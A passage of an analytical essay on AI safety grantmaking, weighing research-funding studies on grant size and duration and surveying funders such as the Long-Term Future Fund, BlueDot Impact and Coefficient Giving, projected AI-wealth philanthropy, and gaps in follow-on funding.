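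Many AI safety grants probably add more research time than the Dutch ones did. Rejected Dutch applicants mostly stayed in academia, where they could often continue their research without the award. An independent alignment researcher who loses a grant may have to take an unrelated job. So the Dutch result, that winners produced no more than rejected applicants, doesn't show that a first grant to someone without a university post is wasted.

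AI safety funders may also be more easily influenced by one another's choices, because several of them share evaluators and Manifund's public endorsements make it easy to rely on a respected person's judgment.

Rejection also risks discouraging good people. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to being funded. A fund that already scores its applications could do this with little effort in the rejection email.

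### Output per dollar in established laboratories

Other researchers have compared how much small and large grants produce per dollar. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They compared each person's grants from the national science council over four years with their papers and citations.

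They assumed that a researcher's output *I* and funding *F* follow the formula *I* = *aF*ᵇ, and estimated the constants *a* and *b* from the data. Returns diminish if *b* is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. Splitting one grant equally between two similar researchers multiplies total output by 2¹⁻ᵇ.

For citations, the exponent *b* relating output to funding was 0.76 in animal biology, 0.73 in ecology and evolution, and 1.14 in chemistry. At these values, splitting one grant into two equal grants would raise total citations by about 18% in animal biology and 21% in ecology and evolution, and lower them by about 9% in chemistry. None of the three estimates differs significantly from 1, so citations could be proportional to funding. The case for smaller grants is clearer for very highly cited papers, where *b* was between 0.22 and 0.43.

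Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure, and researchers whose grants grew didn't become more productive on average. Fortin and Currie conclude that spreading money widely is the better policy, partly because funding more researchers gives more chances of an important discovery.

Their formula can't describe an agenda with a funding threshold. Output per dollar is *aF*ᵇ⁻¹, which keeps falling, keeps rising or stays level as funding grows, so it can't rise to a peak and then fall as it does on an S-shaped curve. When they looked for a bend in the data, they saw a possible flat stretch below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but had too few researchers to be sure. Above the bend, the estimate of *b* for papers in animal biology was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for the whole group. So one of the best-known studies in favor of small grants also contains a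 hint that very small ones achieve little.

Japanese data seem to support small grants for new topics in particular. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, examined 182,810 grants in medicine and the life sciences that began between 1991 and 2013. They searched the lead researchers' papers for emerging keywords, defined as subject terms in the top 5% for growth in a given year. Researchers with larger grants generally used more of these keywords, but grants below 5 million yen (about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar) produced the most emerging keywords per yen.

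This method strongly favors small grants. It credits a grant with every emerging keyword in the lead researcher's papers over the next six years, no matter who paid for the work. If a well-funded laboratory that would have published ten papers anyway receives an extra 1 million yen, the method credits that grant with every emerging keyword in all ten. The method also leaves out papers by other team members unless the lead researcher is an author. This probably understates what larger grants produce, because they tend to support more researchers, though Ohniwa and colleagues worried that counting those papers could bias the comparison, especially for larger grants.

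The wider literature tends to agree. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which measured how scientific performance varied with grant size. In 17 of these, larger grants had no clear effect, did worse, or brought smaller gains above some level. The other two found that larger grants did better but didn't test whether the gains eventually shrank. Most of the evidence comes from observational studies of North American or biomedical research, which may not account for all the differences between researchers who receive large grants and those who receive small ones.

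The point at which returns begin to diminish also varies widely. Among the studies in the review, Berg found only modest gains once a US laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000 a year, while Doyle and colleagues put the turning point for basic mental health research at about $4.5 million per grant. Danthi and colleagues compared two groups of US heart, lung and blood grants, with medians of $1.03 million and $1.87 million, and found similar citation impact per dollar. Evidence of diminishing returns above $250,000 a year does not support making grants as small as $15,000.

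Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, though they think the funding needed for critical mass may not be very high. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær, 2016) reports that studies of research groups generally find a threshold of around five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence of economies of scale beyond it. Some of the studies it cites found no relation between group size and performance.

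If that range applied to AI safety, a new group would need about $500,000 to $2.4 million a year at Hobbhahn's rates of $100,000 to $300,000 per person. That is far more than a typical small grant but much less than Resolution needs for its planned 40 to 80 staff. A 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, is more favorable to large centers. It argues that small groups often have too few people for their exchanges to transform the research, and that some science depends on expensive shared equipment. The equivalent in AI safety may be access to the most advanced AI models and large amounts of computing power.

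We can learn little from these studies about how much money a new agenda needs, because most university researchers already have a salary, an office, students and colleagues before they get a grant. The Japanese grants, for example, don't pay the lead researcher's salary. Suppose a project costs $150,000 a year and a university already covers $120,000 of that. A $30,000 grant would let a professor do the work, so in a study of professors it would look like excellent value, even though an independent researcher would need five times as much to do the same work.

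The results apply best to AI safety researchers at universities or established organizations, who already have a salary and can spend a small grant on an experiment, and least to newcomers who have to live on the grant and work alone.

### Longer grants and more freedom

The best-known evidence for generous funding is *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which studied biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit. The institute appoints scientists for five years, typically renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. If it decides to end their funding, it still supports them for two more years while they look for money elsewhere. Most other US biomedical scientists depend on National Institutes of Health grants, which last three to five years and pay for specific projects.

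The comparison group consisted of scientists with National Institutes of Health funding who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues weighted this group to resemble the Hughes scientists and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that Hughes funding increased a scientist's publications by 39% and the number of those papers in the top 1% for citations by 96%. They also estimated a 35% increase in papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least cited earlier work. The increase in both highly cited and rarely cited papers suggests that the scientists were taking greater risks.

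One of their examples shows how project grants can discourage such risks. In 1980 reviewers at the National Institutes of Health advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter specific genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all of the grant's effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would probably end the funding. The plan worked, and when the grant came up for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize for the research.

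The institute did not assign Hughes funding at random, and it may have picked people who were about to do better work. The scientists may also have benefited from extra money, greater prestige or better students, so the study can't isolate the effect of a longer grant. It also doesn't show that larger grants do more per dollar, since its main results are about output per scientist.

The Hughes study supports the concern that short grants steer people toward easy problems. Three years counts as short in this study, and many AI safety researchers have had grants of six months. But the Hughes scientists already had excellent records and typically ran laboratories of 10 to 25 people, so a fund that gave five years' pay to an unknown newcomer would be taking a much larger risk.

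A five-year term also fits poorly with forecasts like that of Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The Dutch and Japanese studies followed researchers for six years or more. A funder who believes that forecast can't wait that long to see which grants worked.

Small funders could still copy the freedom to change projects and the extra support at the end. Suppose a fund makes six-month grants, renews half of them, and gives everyone else two more months of pay to finish and look for other work. The average initial grant would then cost seven months' pay, so the fund could make about one-seventh fewer of them. But researchers could work on a hard problem for the full six months without spending the last two applying for money.

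## Whether early-stage work still needs separate small funders

When the Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, hardly anyone else would pay an unknown researcher to work on AI safety. By the time it closed in August 2026, several richer organizations would do so, and people in the field now disagree about whether early-stage work still needs separate small funds.

### The closure and the new fund

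Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and warned that the other managers might disagree with parts of his explanation. One reason was that other grantmakers had set up programs that could handle many grants for technical research, policy, fieldbuilding and career changes. The managers also thought they could do more good elsewhere, as Habryka hoped to do with Lightcone Commons. In addition, unusual grants, such as those to for-profit companies or for work close to policy advocacy, caused legal and reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

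The legal friction could leave a gap, because the Transformative AI Fund belongs to the same charity. The new fund's scope includes unusual grants, and its staff are trying to make them easier to handle, but it hasn't yet published any grants that would show whether this has worked. Applicants it can't help could try Lightcone Commons, which can also arrange grants to advocacy groups.

The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and put most of that through the first Lightcone round. The remaining $0.9 million or so went toward starting the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh liked this split partly because the managers could spend the money without lowering their standards much.

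EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000, with few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The fund has promised quarterly reports, the first by the end of 2026, and has asked to be judged by those rather than by its launch post. At the old fund's average grant of $43,000, the new fund's starting balance of about $1 million would pay for 23 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 in the year to March 2023.

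### What larger organizations now pay for

BlueDot Impact now meets much of the demand for small grants. According to Manifund, it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, almost all of them in 2026. That is about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund granted in the year to March 2023. An earlier BlueDot Impact post, *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, describes 77 grants, mostly a few hundred dollars each for computing.

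The running totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, from later in November, show where the money goes.

| Program | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Media Grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

Only the 19 Seed Grants are specifically for starting a project or organization, so BlueDot has replaced less of the old fund than you would expect from its headline total. Some of the money also goes to biosecurity. BlueDot lists ten projects it would like somebody to start with a Seed Grant, and as of November all ten were in biosecurity.

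In September BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers, and the new terms are narrower. The old program gave people in any country money for graduate study or part-time preparation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. The new grants require a full-time commitment and generally don't pay for a master's degree or PhD, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China.

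Alexandra Souly, for example, used a Coefficient Giving grant for a master's degree in machine learning. She later co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how well AI models resist jailbreaks, and now works at UK AISI. To get that grant today under BlueDot's rules, she would need an exception. BlueDot may be right that a degree is rarely the fastest way into the field, but an applicant who does need one has lost a likely source of funding.

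Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's program for founders, starts at $200,000. Above the first tier, Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and a top tier of $20 million to more than $200 million. Founders can get first-tier money before they set up a legal entity, so a strong candidate may never need a $25,000 grant. Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts and offering a bounty for referring successful founders. Project Tailwind is much less suitable for someone who wants three months to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing.

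Resolution also has a small regranting budget, though it hasn't published a figure. Part of the budget will go to infrastructure that the whole field uses. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and has provided $25.6 million of the $71 million that BlueDot has raised. Resolution and BlueDot can choose grantees that Coefficient Giving would not have chosen, but both would be vulnerable if Coefficient Giving cut its spending.

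EA Funds defends the new fund partly by pointing out that many institutions don't write first checks of about $25,000. This is true of several large funders that Manifund profiles. Macroscopic's grants start at $100,000, the Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money.

But a first grant is easier to find than it was a year ago. BlueDot's Seed Grants start at $20,000 and cover almost the same range as the new fund's. Manifund's Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, has $500,000 to give, mainly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and aims to decide within about a week. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund for individuals and young organizations. Because some of these are separate small funders, their arrival weakens the case for any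 one small funder, including the Transformative AI Fund, more than it weakens the case for having small funders at all.

### Whether more evaluators would help

Parikh doubts that a shortage of "evaluator hours" is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them. He doubts that full-time grantmakers are well placed to do this, partly because their commitments to people in the field can make it hard to change their minds.

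Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, had argued nearly the opposite in May. In its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, and that most of that money depends on very few advisers. A new hire there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

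Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, was puzzled by this. He could immediately name five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and he noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators move millions to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that if this is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, perhaps the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

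Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can remain short of money for several reasons. It may want funders other than Coefficient Giving, or its next project may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to have time to review it. He also expected the new hires on his team to spend most of their time working out which projects are missing and recruiting founders for them. This takes far longer than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving had closed one open call to make room for it.

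Parikh and Muehlhauser are partly talking about different work. Deciding which organization should exist takes the kind of judgement Parikh wants, and finding someone to run it takes Muehlhauser's staff many hours. Small, simple grants need much less judgement and staff time. For example, BlueDot made 104 Rapid Grants in 17 days this October.

A grantmaker would have to make 1,200 grants of $25,000 to move Muehlhauser's $30 million a year, or about five every working day. Coefficient Giving can pay another organization to make such grants, as it has with BlueDot, but it is unlikely to make many itself.

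### How much money is coming

EA Funds argues for starting organizations before the new money arrives. Its case relies on an estimate of that money. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that wealth from AI companies will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. This total covers every cause, and only part of it would go to AI safety.

The lower figure starts with three pools of money:

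- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders own perhaps 13% of the company and have pledged 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $900 billion, that is about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have perhaps $60 billion set aside for charity. An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion assumed a valuation of $350 billion, so scaling it up gives $51 billion to $103 billion, and $60 billion is toward the low end.

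The total is about $370 billion, and Ransohoff assumes donors will want to spend 10% of it a year. The upper figure, $111 billion, comes from doubling both companies' valuations and raising the rate to 15%.

Anthropic went public in November and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). At that valuation, with Ransohoff's other assumptions unchanged, the founders' pledge would be worth about $180 billion and the employees' money about $120 billion.

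The spending rate is much less certain. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 10% of its stake each year, it would spend $22 billion a year. Manifund reports that in June the foundation planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programs over the next year, around half a percent of its stake.

| Assumptions | Spending per year |
|---|---|
| Ransohoff's lower estimate | $37 billion |
| Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, everyone spends 10% | $52 billion |
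| The same, but the OpenAI Foundation spends $1 billion | $31 billion |
| Ransohoff's valuations, and the OpenAI Foundation spends $1 billion | $16 billion |
| Ransohoff's valuations, everyone spends 1.5% | $5.6 billion |

The 1.5% comes from the political theorist Rob Reich, who debated the estimate with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. That rate seems to refer to their whole fortunes, so it is probably too low for money already pledged to charity. But Reich worried about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them wait indefinitely to pass the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts could still pay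 out nothing for decades.

Reich thought the estimate could also be far too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to give quickly. Berger found 10% plausible but thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Berger as saying that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how large it might become.

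Even on a low estimate, the money could matter a lot to a field this small. If AI safety received 5% of $16 billion, a share chosen only for illustration, it would get $800 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to commit a little over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

An article in Fortune (2026) argues that philanthropy doesn't have to build new infrastructure for AI wealth, because the 1.8 million existing American nonprofits already put about $600 billion a year to use. Ransohoff agrees that the sector could probably absorb another $50 billion, but asks whether the new donors would want to fund what it does. A donor who cares about AI alignment has far fewer places to give than one who cares about hunger and can give to an existing food bank. Alexander's five organizations would use up only $50 million.

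Halcyon Futures, which helps start organizations in AI safety and related fields, reports that its 30 new organizations and companies have raised $500 million in follow-on funding, or about $17 million each. At that rate, the expected $800 million would fund about 48 such groups. If one in ten of the Transformative AI Fund's first 23 grants led to a group like that, the fund would produce about two. Existing groups could use some of the remaining money by expanding, as Epoch AI is doing by roughly tripling its capacity. The expected money is a good reason to start more organizations now, but the new fund would have to become much larger to make a visible difference.

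Money may not be what stops founders, either. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser wrote in December 2025 that funders receive no promising application for most of the work they want done. Small grants would help if the risk of trying puts off good founders, but would do little if those people are happily employed at AI companies, where Coefficient Giving thinks many potential founders work.

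### Getting from the first grant to the next

A project that has done well on $50,000 may next need $500,000, which is more than the Transformative AI Fund or BlueDot will usually give. Several funders nominally cover the range from about $150,000 to $2 million.

| Source | Size of grant | How to apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | Open form | About 4 weeks |
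| Transformative AI Fund | Rarely above $300,000 | Open form | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $549,000 on average in 2026 | Yearly deadline | About 5 months |
| Lightcone Commons | No published range | Open form | About 2 months planned for the first round |
| Project Tailwind, first tier | $200,000 to $2 million | Expression of interest | "Rapid" after a pitch meeting |
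| Halcyon Futures | Up to $3 million for a nonprofit | Email | Not published |

Other programs make grants in this range but open only occasionally. UK AISI chose 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, which has £27 million available, so the average grant is at most £450,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects, or about $460,000 each, but that fund seems to be winding down. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, in a call that closed in August.

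The funding gap for early-stage work is now more about timing than grant size. Suppose a researcher starts a six-month seed grant on January 1 and has good results by mid-April. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps to its 2026 calendar, the researcher can apply by April 22 and will get an answer on September 30, three months after the seed money runs out. At $10,000 a month, covering those three months costs $30,000, more than the $25,000 first grant that EA Funds describes.

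A speculation grant could cover those months. Speculators now have about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the program began. Lightcone Commons could also solve the problem if it reaches its goal of monthly rounds. It planned to close its second round in mid-December, less than four months after applications for the first one closed.

BlueDot offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. These introductions are useful but don't guarantee a review. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer everyone who contacts Project Tailwind, and it automatically filters out submissions flagged as AI-generated.

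### When the likely next funder says no

Some projects have only one realistic source of follow-on funding, and that funder may turn them down for reasons unrelated to their quality. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* acknowledges that Good Ventures, its main source of money, isn't well placed to support some organizations and areas, and asks other donors to help. SaferAI, the French group that couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, is one example.

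The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar problem. The head of the company that runs its process said in September that some applications recommended by the fund's evaluators did not go ahead. In October the fund withdrew another recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, after it had paid a speculation grant. Funders on Lightcone Commons cannot block one another's grants, so a project that one donor finds unacceptable can still get money from another.

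A second funder also helps when the first runs out of time to evaluate applications. Astral Codex Ten told its 612 unsuccessful applicants in 2025 that it had turned down some good ideas because it couldn't study them closely enough.

Suppose 100 projects finish their seed grants and half of them are good. The main follow-on funder has time to examine 60, chosen at random. It funds 80% of the good projects it examines and 20% of the bad ones.

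| Result | Good projects | Bad projects | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined and funded | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Examined and refused | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Never examined | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The main funder misses 26 good projects, 20 of which it never looked at. In this example, a second funder would fund more of the missed good projects by reading the unread applications than by reconsidering the rejected ones. If the second funder knows which 40 applications went unread, it can start with those, half of which are good, compared with 37% of all 70 unfunded projects.

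After Muehlhauser listed the reasons good organizations go short of money, one reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. Some applicants might not want funders to share that information, so Coefficient Giving could instead send each applicant the reason and let them decide whether to share it.
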